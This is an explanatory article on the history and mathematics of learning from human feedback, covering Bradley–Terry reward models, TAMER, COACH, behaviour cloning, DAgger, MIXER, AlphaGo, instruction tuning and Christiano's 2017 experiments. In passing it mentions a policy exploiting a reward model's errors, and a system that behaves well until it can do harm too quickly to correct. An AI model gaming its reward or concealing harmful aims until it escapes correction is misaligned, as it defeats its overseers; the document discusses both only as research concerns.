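The loss is 0.69 if the model scores the two responses equally, 0.31 if it scores the chosen one higher by 1, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen one lower by 1. A gradient step raises the score of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the gradient for each score equals the probability the model gave to the rejected response being preferred, which is 0.05 for a pair the model ranks correctly by a margin of 3 and 0.95 for a pair it ranks wrongly by the same margin.

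The rewards of A, B and C were given in the three-response example. Suppose instead that they are unknown and labellers compare B with A and C with B many times. B beats A 73% of the time, and C beats B equally often. If the model gives B a probability $p$ of beating A, the average loss on that pair is $-0.73\log p-0.27\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p=0.73$. The reward gap between B and A is then $\log(0.73/0.27)$, or 0.99. The gap between C and B is the same, so if A's reward is set to zero, the fitted rewards of A, B and C are very nearly 0, 1 and 2.

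The Bradley–Terry model can predict how often C would beat A, even though no labeller has compared them, by multiplying the odds along a chain. B beats A at 2.7 to 1 and C beats B at 2.7 to 1, so C should beat A at 7.3 to 1, or 88% of the time. The simplest case of Thurstone's model predicts 89% from the same data.

Even at the best fit, the average loss is 0.58, because the labellers do not always make the same choice. If they always preferred B to A, the loss would keep falling as the gap between the scores grew, and no finite gap would minimize it. Zermelo met this problem with players who had won all their games. A small penalty on large scores prevents it.

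Zermelo's model has one number for each player, so it cannot rate a player who has played no games. A reward model computes its score from the text of a response, so it can score responses that no labeller has compared. Developers usually build one by taking a language model and adding an output layer that produces a single number, as *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes.

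### The arbitrary zero

The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so rewards of 10, 11 and 12 would fit the comparisons exactly as well as 0, 1 and 2. The comparisons therefore can't determine the zero point, which has to be chosen separately. Thurstone placed one specimen at zero. Zermelo made his players' strengths add up to 100, and Bradley and Terry made theirs add up to 1. Fixing the sum also fixes the zero point, because rewards correspond to the logarithms of strengths, and multiplying every strength by a constant adds a constant to every logarithm.

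Labellers compare language model responses to the same prompt, so the reward's zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. A response with a reward of 5 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response with a reward of 2 on another. A positive reward also does not mean that a response is good, because labellers who see two useless answers still choose between them. These limitations do not harm policy gradient training with a suitable baseline.

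The data determine the unit of the reward scale, but not its zero. Rewards of 0, 2 and 4 would wrongly predict that B beats A 88% of the time. However, the unit measures how reliably labellers prefer one response to another, not how much the difference matters. If all labellers notice a spelling mistake but few notice a wrong drug dose, the spelling mistake lowers the reward more.

### Scores from a trainer: TAMER and COACH

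Much of the early work on human feedback in reinforcement learning used approval signals rather than comparisons. In TAMER, Knox and Stone's 2008 Tetris program, a trainer watched each piece land and could respond with a positive or negative number. The program described the board by 22 features, such as column heights and the number of holes, and fitted a linear function to predict the trainer's number from changes in those features. It looked only one placement ahead because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer had already considered the long-term consequences.

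Nine people trained TAMER, four of whom had no background in computer science. By the third game it cleared an average of about 66 lines per game. Several programs that learned from the game's own score took a hundred games or more to change their initial policy. After thousands of games, however, the best of them cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, while TAMER hardly improved after the third game. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they could not make it play any better. Knox and Stone suspected that the simple learning rule and the linear model limited its improvement. They also recognised that the feedback itself posed a problem, because trainers raise their standards as the learner improves and so give the same move a different rating later.

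MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this directly. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. For the first two rounds, each person's dog either cut through the forbidden cells, took a safe detour or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the safe detour, and participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. The first step of the detour averaged +9.8 from people whose dog had been cutting through the forbidden cells, −18.3 from those whose dog had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been taking the best route.

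MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that people's feedback resembles an advantage, because it depends on how the learner already behaves. In the three-response example, B has an advantage of +0.5 under the base model, but −1 once the policy always gives C, although its reward is still 1. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore uses the trainer's signal in place of the advantage in the policy gradient, without a critic or reward model. They used it to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. When praise for a well-learned action fades, TAMER would rate the action as poor and could unlearn it, whereas COACH would stop changing the policy.

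COACH converges to a local optimum if the feedback equals the advantage on average, and *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) extends the proof to a version in which feedback also applies to earlier actions. But the advantage depends on the current policy, which a human trainer can only estimate by watching the agent. In the version for deep networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), the signal is −1, 0 or 1, which gives the sign of the advantage but not its size. COACH also needs the trainer to be present throughout training, because it learns no reward function that could score new behaviour, and feedback on an earlier policy may be wrong for the current one.

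Comparisons partly avoid the problem of shifting standards. Thurstone noted that a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, and whatever raises both impressions equally cancels out when the judge compares them.

### Learning from ranked behaviour

Preference-based reinforcement learning made comparisons the main source of information. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag were working on robot swarms, where an expert can see whether the swarm behaves well but cannot write a reward for each robot or demonstrate what it should do. In their 2011 method, a robot runs a policy and the expert says whether the result is better or worse than the best so far. The program then updates its model of the expert's preferences and proposes another policy.

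The model is a utility function that scores a complete run of behaviour. The program groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes each run by the fraction of time it spends in each cluster. The utility is a weighted sum of those fractions, and the program chooses the weights so that preferred runs score higher by a margin. Choosing weights this way has the same purpose as the Bradley–Terry loss, but doesn't model probabilities.

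A cluster that no earlier run has visited gets a weight of zero, so the utility does not reward trying anything new. The 2011 method added a bonus for variety to address this. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) considered all the weightings consistent with the expert's answers so far and chose the next policy by how useful the expert's verdict on it would be. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two small benchmarks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and scheduling simulated cancer treatment. However, the expert had to judge whole runs, and the program searched directly over a policy's parameters, where a small change can alter the behaviour completely.

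Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) compared actions rather than policies. From a given state, their method tries each action, follows the current policy to the end of the run, and ranks the actions by their outcomes. It learns to predict that ranking from the state. Akrour and colleagues contrasted this with their own approach because each ranking holds only for one state and one current policy. The method also requires many runs from the same starting point, which is easy in a simulator but hard on a physical robot.

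Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli (2012) reduced the work of each judgement by asking the expert to compare two short runs from the same state. Their program learned a target policy directly, by keeping a probability distribution over the policies the expert might have in mind and updating it after each answer. The answers in their experiments were simulated. Christiano and colleagues also used short clips in 2017, but with human judges.

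### One scale for everyone

A reward model fitted to many people's comparisons relies on three assumptions from the older work: that quality lies on one scale, that choices are transitive, and that different raters' choices can be pooled.

The Bradley–Terry model requires more than transitive preferences, because it also fixes how strong the preference between distant options must be. Suppose labellers in the example compared C with A and chose C only 70% of the time instead of 88%. No three scores would fit all the data. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit reduces both gaps between neighbouring scores to about 0.63 and predicts 65%, 65% and 78%, which is wrong for every pair. If the preferences form a circle, with each response beating the next 73% of the time, the fitted rewards are all equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair.

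Statisticians can test for such failures. Bradley found no sign that the model was wrong in a taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. In his experience, the model usually fitted food and consumer tests well, and when it failed, one item often had a characteristic that the others lacked. This is only mildly reassuring for comparisons of language model responses, which differ in accuracy, length, tone and much else at once.

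Pooling comparisons from several raters can fail even when each rater is consistent. Thurstone thought it safe to combine judges as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper included an example of a split group, in which two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets and compared each pair of diets five times.

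| Diet | Wins, judge 1 | Wins, judge 2 | Pooled wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 20 |
| 2 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 12 of 20 |
| 3 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 20 |

The two judges' pooled wins give no evidence that diet matters. The test statistic is 1.07, below the 5.99 that chance alone would exceed one time in twenty. The statistic for disagreement between the judges is 8.50, which is above that threshold. One judge disliked the first diet and the other liked it best, so combining their results hid both opinions.

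Lambert and colleagues make the broader criticism that RLHF treats costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable although the ideas come from different fields. Engineers in control theory measure costs such as energy use, and can often calculate the best behaviour. Rewards come from the psychology of animal learning. Human preferences change over time, depend on how an interface presents the options, and may not be comparable between people. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person whose choices among gambles satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the average of one utility function. Their theorem is the usual justification for using a single score, but in a 2026 lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert maintained that essentially none of its conditions hold in RLHF.

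This is a serious objection to treating the learned reward as a measure of what people value. It has less force against using the reward to predict choices, since the Bradley–Terry model allows for inconsistent choices and its predictions can be checked on new comparisons. Predicting choices is not enough for RLHF, however, because it trains a policy to maximize the reward, and the policy may exploit the reward model's errors.

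### What pooling computes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when raters' choices depend on "hidden context", meaning anything missing from the model's input. Examples are the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed or a passing mood. They proved that if labellers compare all pairs equally often and the model can assign any scores, the fitted rewards rank the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here means the average share of comparisons each response wins against the others. Zermelo had proved a similar result for chess. Glickman notes that when all players meet equally often, their fitted strengths rank them by total score.

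A made-up case shows how this differs from a majority vote. Labellers rank three responses to a question, one witty, one plain and one vague. 60% of them rank the witty response first, the plain one second and the vague one last. The other 40% dislike jokes, so they rank the plain response first, the vague one second and the witty one last.

| Response | Wins against witty | Wins against plain | Wins against vague | Average | Fitted reward |
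|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witty | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Plain | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| Vague | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The plain response gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers the witty one to either alternative. Without the vague response, the witty one would have come first, so the learned order of two responses can depend on which other responses the labellers saw. The outcome is not obviously bad, since no labeller ranks the plain response last. But labellers can also benefit from misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who prefer the witty response falsely claimed to prefer vague to plain, the average for plain would fall to 40% and the witty response would win.

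Comparisons also omit how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from a mention of the grant and 20% gain 10, mentioning it benefits users by 1.2 units on average, but the mention loses 80% of comparisons and gets a reward 1.39 lower than leaving it out. The researchers proved that no algorithm can always rank responses by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. Numerical ratings could in principle recover that ranking, but only if people used the numbers consistently, and experience with TAMER and COACH suggests that they do not.

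According to the same paper, pooling is harmless if the differences between raters act like random noise, independent and with the same distribution for every response. The learned order then matches the order of average benefit. Pooling becomes a problem when raters' disagreement depends on the content of the responses, as in the pork and joke examples.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed a remedy: the reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each response, and a wide spread indicates that the response is disputed. They tested this on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which labellers had judged half the pairs of responses for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The model's input did not show which criterion had been used for a pair. The test used pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

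| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed score levels, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, using a pessimistic score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A response has only a 1% chance of scoring below its pessimistic score. The improvement came from penalising disputed responses, since predicting a distribution did not help by itself. The test measured only how the reward models ranked existing responses, without using the models to train a policy.

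These methods have not replaced the single score. Lambert reported in 2026 that almost everyone still reduces human judgements to a chosen and a rejected response and trains on the Bradley–Terry loss, even when labellers also recorded how much better one response was. Written critiques and judgements of individual passages carry more information, but they are harder to collect and few developers use them extensively. *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF Book, still describes the reward model as at best compressing many dimensions into one number.

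Developers have also reduced their reliance on human preferences. Where a program can check the answer, it can build the comparison pairs, for example by pairing a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one, or a response that follows an instruction to write in lowercase with one that ignores it. Lambert notes that in such narrow domains these pairs can work better than judgements of quality. The method doesn't work for choices with no right answer, such as his example of two poems about a goldfish.

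## Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate human demonstrations token by token. Demonstrations supply better responses than the ones the model already produces, which comparisons can only rank. Robotics researchers call this technique behaviour cloning, and an early system trained this way steered a van.

### ALVINN and behaviour cloning

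ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) drove a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained the 1988 version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads rather than on human driving. Each picture was paired with the turn that would bring the van to the centre of the road. The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

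A few years later, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained the network on a person's driving instead of simulated roads. While the person drove at about 4 miles per hour, the program took the camera image as the input and the person's steering direction as the correct output. After about five minutes, the network could steer by itself, including on new stretches of road, at up to the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour.

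A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the demonstrations contained no examples of returning from the edge. Pomerleau's software therefore shifted every image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and adjusted the steering direction to match. This worked because simple geometry gives the right steering for a displaced van, but there is no similar way to calculate the right continuation for a text that has gone wrong.

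### Matching the demonstrators' frequencies

Behaviour cloning treats demonstrations as pairs of a state and the action the teacher took there, and minimises the cross-entropy on those actions. For a language model, whose actions are tokens, the loss on a demonstration $y$ for a prompt $x$ is

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{k}\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})=-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

SFT uses the same loss as base model training. But developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write responses rather than requests, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF.

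If a share $q_i$ of the demonstrations for a prompt are response $i$, and the model gives that response probability $p_i$, the average loss is the cross-entropy $H(q,p)$. This differs from $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ only by a term that does not depend on the model, so the loss is lowest when $p=q$, where the model gives each response as often as the demonstrators wrote it. The derivative of the loss with respect to a response's logit is $p_i-q_i$, so each gradient step lowers the logits of responses the model gives too often and raises those of responses it gives too rarely.

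In the three-response example, suppose that demonstrators write B and C equally often and never write A.

| Response | Base model | Share of demonstrations | Derivative | After one step | At the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | 0.39 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.18 | 0.5 |

The step uses a learning rate of 1. Real training only approaches the last column, because a probability of exactly zero would need an infinitely low logit.

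This calculation doesn't use the rewards. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, imitation raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1.5, which is the demonstrators' own average. If B had a reward of −10, the trained model would still produce it half the time. If the demonstrators carelessly wrote A in one case out of ten, the model would learn that too. A policy gradient method, by contrast, would keep shifting probability towards C.

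Real datasets rarely contain several demonstrations for one prompt. The network has to generalise from similar prompts, so it matches frequencies only approximately.

### How errors compound

A cloned policy's actions determine which states it reaches, so one mistake can lead to others, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) bounded the effect of these mistakes for a task of $T$ steps with a penalty of at most 1 per step. If the policy errs at an average rate $\epsilon$ in the states its teacher visits, its total penalty can exceed the teacher's by at most $T^2\epsilon$.

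The square arises because a first mistake may take the policy into states its teacher never visited, where nothing in training prevents it from going wrong at every remaining step. If the risk of a first mistake is $\epsilon$ at each step, the expected number of mistakes is at most $\epsilon T(T+1)/2$. If the same total risk, $\epsilon T$, falls entirely on the first step, the expected number can reach $T^2\epsilon$.

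Over 100 steps, a policy with an error rate of one in a thousand would make 0.1 mistakes on average if its mistakes did not affect later steps, while the bound allows 10. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem for which the expected number works out to 4.7.

Their remedy was to get the expert's advice in the states the learner reaches. The algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), trains a policy on demonstrations, runs it, and asks the expert which action was right in each state it visited. It adds the answers to the dataset, retrains on everything and repeats. The states are on-policy, although the actions are the expert's. If the expert could recover from any single mistake at a cost of at most $u$, the extra cost is about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error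 rate in the learner's own states. The extra cost therefore grows linearly with the length of the task instead of quadratically.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. With ordinary cloning, training on more of the human driver's laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly identical. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In a Super Mario game, the teacher was a planning program that always jumped obstacles from a distance. The cloned policy often got stuck up against obstacles, a position the planner had never been in, while the policy trained with DAgger learned to get free.

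More recent theory gives plain cloning a better guarantee than the quadratic bound. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed cross-entropy on whole demonstrations instead of adding up errors step by step. They showed that the number of demonstrations needed need not grow with the length of the task if one network handles all steps and can represent the teacher exactly, and the total reward has a fixed range. Without further assumptions, querying the teacher as DAgger does cannot improve on this.

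These conditions may not hold for text. Human writers do not always respond to a prompt in the same way, and Foster and colleagues found that quadratic growth can return with such variable teachers when rewards accumulate at every step. A network may also be unable to represent its teachers exactly. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which no parameter setting fits every context. Minimising the cross-entropy in this case worsens the fit to the common context in order to fit a rare one. Even with unlimited data, the resulting error exceeds the best achievable by a factor proportional to the length of the text.

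### Exposure bias in generated text

During supervised training, a language model predicts each token from text that people wrote, but when it generates a response, it predicts each token from its own earlier output. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) called this mismatch exposure bias and expected it to make errors accumulate quickly.

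In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun gave a simple version of the worry that errors compound. If each token has a probability $e$ of being wrong, a response of $n$ tokens is entirely right with probability $(1-e)^n$. For 1,000 tokens and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the assumption that errors compound uniformly. On reasoning problems, drawing several responses and taking the most common answer improves accuracy, whereas if errors compounded uniformly, the extra responses would only add more failures.

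*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect directly. The researchers trained a language model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue real passages and passages it had generated itself. If errors accumulate, the real passages should lead to better continuations, and the advantage should grow with the length of the passage. They scored the continuations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with human-written references. For passages of 20 to 60 tokens, the score after real text was between 0.998 and 1.003 times the score after the model's own text, with no upward trend. Even when the words in a passage were shuffled, the model recovered and wrote fairly good text.

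Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) came to the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They found that errors accumulate and make the generated text worse, and that perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, does not capture this. Jiang and colleagues still describe the practical importance of exposure bias as debated. The measurements by He and colleagues are good evidence against a rapid collapse within a paragraph, but word overlap is a crude measure that would hardly register a false statement that later sentences build on.

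### Why imitation came before reinforcement learning

A policy gradient method trains on the policy's own samples, so it has no exposure bias, but it can learn only from the responses it samples. Suppose that in the three-response example, C has a probability of one in a million, with A at about 0.6 and B at about 0.4. In batches of 1,000 samples, C would appear in about one batch in a thousand. The average policy gradient for its logit, $p_C(r_C-0.4)$, would be 0.0000016.

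If half the demonstrations are C, the supervised gradient for the same logit has a size of 0.5. When the policy hardly ever produces the right response, imitation therefore still gives a strong signal, while the policy gradient is almost zero. If all the sampled responses earn the same reward, a policy gradient with a suitable baseline is zero.

Ranzato and colleagues noted that an untrained model is about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among all 10,000 words of its vocabulary, while one of their trained models was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50. Over ten words, this difference makes a typical human sentence about $10^{23}$ times more probable under the trained model.

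### MIXER: from cross-entropy to REINFORCE

Ranzato and colleagues, at Facebook, designed their training method to address this problem. They wanted to optimise the measures researchers used to judge generated text, which were BLEU for translations and image captions and ROUGE-2 for headlines. ROUGE-2 is the share of the reference's two-word sequences that also appear in the output. Neither measure is differentiable, so they used the relevant one as the reward for REINFORCE and gave it at the end of each sentence. The reward came from comparing the output with a human-written reference, so this was not yet learning from human preferences.

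MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce) starts by training the network on human text with cross-entropy alone. It then keeps cross-entropy for all but the last two or three words of each sentence and trains those with REINFORCE. In later rounds, the REINFORCE portion grows by two or three words at a time until it covers the whole sentence. For a 15-word headline and steps of three words, the model first writes only words 13 to 15 itself, then words 10 to 15, and so on.

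The table compares MIXER with two supervised methods. "Mixed inputs" sometimes feeds the model its own previous word during training, but keeps the next word of the human text as the target.

| Training | Headlines | Translation | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 13.01 | 17.74 | 27.8 |
| Mixed inputs | 12.18 | 20.12 | 28.16 |
| MIXER | 16.22 | 20.73 | 29.16 |

Training on a mix of human words and the model's own words resembles DAgger, except that no expert supplies the word that should follow the model's partial sentence. The target still comes from the same position in the human text. If the human text is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the target for the next word is "walk" again.

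MIXER had the best score on every task. It both exposes the model to its own output and optimises the final measure, and either could explain its advantage. Mixed inputs alone achieved most of the gain on translation, but they lowered the score on headlines, so the gain there probably came from the reward.

REINFORCE from a random start never converged within a reasonable time, and combining the two losses without the gradual schedule also failed. Training a headline model for ROUGE-2 improved that score but gave a BLEU score of 5.80, compared with 8.16 for the model trained only by imitation.

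### AlphaGo's two training steps

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, used the same order on a much larger scale. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a 13-layer network to predict human moves, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an internet server. After about three weeks of training on 50 graphics processors, the network predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program.

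A second network started from the same parameters and learned by REINFORCE. It played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself to reduce the risk of overfitting to the latest one. Every move received the game's final result as its reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training took one day and 1.28 million games.

The second network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. It also won 85% against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, while choosing its moves without lookahead. An earlier network from another group, trained only by imitation, had won 11% against Pachi.

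In the complete AlphaGo program, however, the imitation network was more useful for suggesting moves. AlphaGo looks ahead by exploring moves to which a policy network assigns high probability. Silver and colleagues supposed that human play offers a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. This fits the two training objectives, since cross-entropy reproduces the spread of moves in the demonstrations and nothing in the policy-gradient objective preserves it. The stronger, reinforcement-learned network was still valuable because its games provided the data for a third network, which estimated who would win from a given position.

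Go programs do not strictly need the imitation step, and DeepMind later trained a stronger one without human games. A player choosing random moves beats an equally bad opponent about half the time, so self-play provides a signal from the start, but a language model writing random words has no such opponent. Go also has an exact reward, so a program that moves away from human play cannot exploit errors in the score.

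### Instruction tuning

MIXER and AlphaGo used imitation to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning, which is SFT on many tasks stated in words, developed separately to make one model handle tasks it had not been trained on. Lambert traces it partly to T5, a Google model from 2020 that treated every language task as turning one text into another.

FLAN and T0, both from 2021, added explicit instructions. According to Durrett's 2026 lecture course, *Building LLM Reasoners*, T0's developers had contributors write prompts for existing labelled datasets, explaining each task in ordinary language. They then fine-tuned a T5 model on this collection and tested it on tasks that were absent from training and described only by a new prompt. By October 2022, Google had extended the approach to 1,800 tasks and a 540-billion-parameter model, Flan-PaLM.

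The answers in these collections came from datasets built for other purposes. Durrett recalls that models trained on them could do many tasks but did not feel broadly useful. InstructGPT's labellers instead wrote demonstrations for the kinds of request its users made.

Since then, models have taken over much of the writing. In 2023, researchers created Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on 52,000 responses generated by an OpenAI model. Lambert describes the now dominant recipe, which starts with good prompts, often written by people. A strong model produces variations on them, and the same model or another writes the responses. Datasets have also grown. Soon after ChatGPT's release, about 10,000 good human-written examples could be enough for a leading result. The dataset for Tülu 3, in 2024, held about 300 million tokens, and the dataset for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, a year later,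 held about 20 billion.

Frequency matching applies to these examples too, so the student model picks up its teacher's habits along with its knowledge. Durrett reports that in OpenThoughts, a project that trained small models on the written reasoning of larger ones, QwQ-32B was a better teacher than the stronger R1. Filtering the questions for quality was important, but removing incorrect answers did not help. Developers still need people to write examples in areas where existing models are weak, which Lambert says include professional work in healthcare and law.

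## The first combinations, in games and simulated robots

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind combined two of these techniques by fitting a reward model to human comparisons and using its scores to train a policy with policy gradients. A second project added demonstrations the following year. Both teams mostly chose tasks with a built-in score because they could hide it from the policy during training and use it to measure what the policy had learned.

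### The motive

Paul Christiano, who began the project at OpenAI, later explained his reasons in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system (make it act as people intend) was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it to produce highly rated actions. He expected simple versions of this to have problems, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct.

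Christiano was interested in more elaborate methods that might deal with this. One was iterated amplification, which *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes as building a training signal for difficult problems out of solutions to easier ones. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to were not interested in the deeper problems of training on expensive human evaluations, because they thought it was impractical for more mundane reasons. The elaborate methods needed the same feedback, so he set out to show that the basic version worked. He considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that using real people would be more convincing.

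Christiano had described the practical obstacle in *Efficient feedback*, an earlier essay on the website Arbital. Developers can reuse a database of human-written answers to train many question-answering systems, but ratings of one system's answers are specific to that system and go out of date as it changes. He proposed training an evaluator alongside the system to predict the ratings. He thought people's rising standards might cause fewer problems for comparisons than for scores.

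### Three processes at once

The 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues runs three processes simultaneously. In the first, the policy acts in a game or simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward that the reward model predicts. In the second, a program picks pairs of short clips of this behaviour and shows them to a person, who chooses the better clip in each pair, calls the two equal or answers "can't tell". In the third, supervised learning fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far. No process waits for the others, so the policy trains on a recent version of the reward model and people judge recent behaviour.

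Each clip lasted one to two seconds, which was 25 time steps on Atari. The reward model assigns a reward to each time step, and the Bradley–Terry loss applies to the totals for the two clips. If each of the 25 steps in one clip scores 0.04 more than the corresponding step in the other, the totals differ by 1, and the model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 73% of the time. Labellers therefore don't have to say which moments in a clip were good, but the reward model has to infer this from many comparisons.

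Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, labellers spent much of their time working out what was going on. Christiano and colleagues looked for the shortest length at which judging time began to rise in proportion to clip length.

They also assumed that labellers answer at random 10% of the time. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts almost no mistakes when one clip is far better, but people sometimes slip even when the choice is obvious. The adjusted loss replaces the model's probability $p$ for a choice with $0.9p+0.05$. If the model gives the first clip a 99.9% chance of being picked and the labeller picks the second, the ordinary loss is 6.9 and the adjusted loss is 3.0, so one slip distorts the reward model less.

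The reward was the average output of an ensemble of three reward models, each fitted to a different random resample of the comparisons. The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people those on which the three models disagreed most.

The reward model keeps changing, so behaviour that earned a high reward earlier may not do so later. Christiano and colleagues therefore preferred policy gradient methods, which other researchers had already used successfully with changing rewards. They chose A2C for the Atari games and TRPO for the robots. The only setting they adjusted was TRPO's entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the choice of actions random, because the policy might otherwise stop exploring while the reward was still changing.

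They also removed hints about the goal. If an episode ends whenever a robot falls over, the policy can learn something about falling without any reward. They replaced such endings with a penalty that the policy had to learn about through feedback. In the Atari games, they covered the score with a black rectangle.

### Results with human labellers

The eight robot tasks ranged from balancing a pendulum to running. Christiano and colleagues also trained policies on the true reward and on "synthetic" comparisons, in which a program always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward, although learning was less stable. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. Each human result came from a single run, and one of the researchers judged the clips for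 two of the tasks.

With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, probably because the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success. On a task with a robot called Ant, human comparisons worked clearly better than synthetic ones. Labellers had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

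On seven Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons gave mixed results. On most, human feedback did about as well as synthetic feedback or slightly worse, and it often did only about as well as synthetic feedback that used 40% fewer labels. Christiano and colleagues suspected that this was because labellers made mistakes, were inconsistent with one another, and worked uneven hours, which concentrated the comparisons on a few stages of training.

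In Enduro, a driving game in which the player scores by overtaking, A2C did better with human feedback than with the game's score. A policy that acts at random hardly ever overtakes, so A2C learned little from the score, but labellers rewarded any progress towards passing a car. Deep Q-learning could reach similar results from the score, so human feedback had a clear advantage only over A2C trained on the score.

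With human feedback, the policy never learned to clear the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, also lists Breakout as a failure.

The researchers then taught behaviours for which no score existed, making the comparisons themselves. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip, and that the resulting backflip was less elegant. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. With about 1,300, a policy for Enduro learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background confused it. The only evidence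 for these behaviours is video, since they had no score.

Labellers took three to five seconds per comparison and saw less than 1% of the policy's behaviour. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that computing cost about $25 and 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already similar, the researchers saw little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons much further. This answered the objection that human evaluations were too expensive, at least for tasks that a non-expert can judge in a few seconds.

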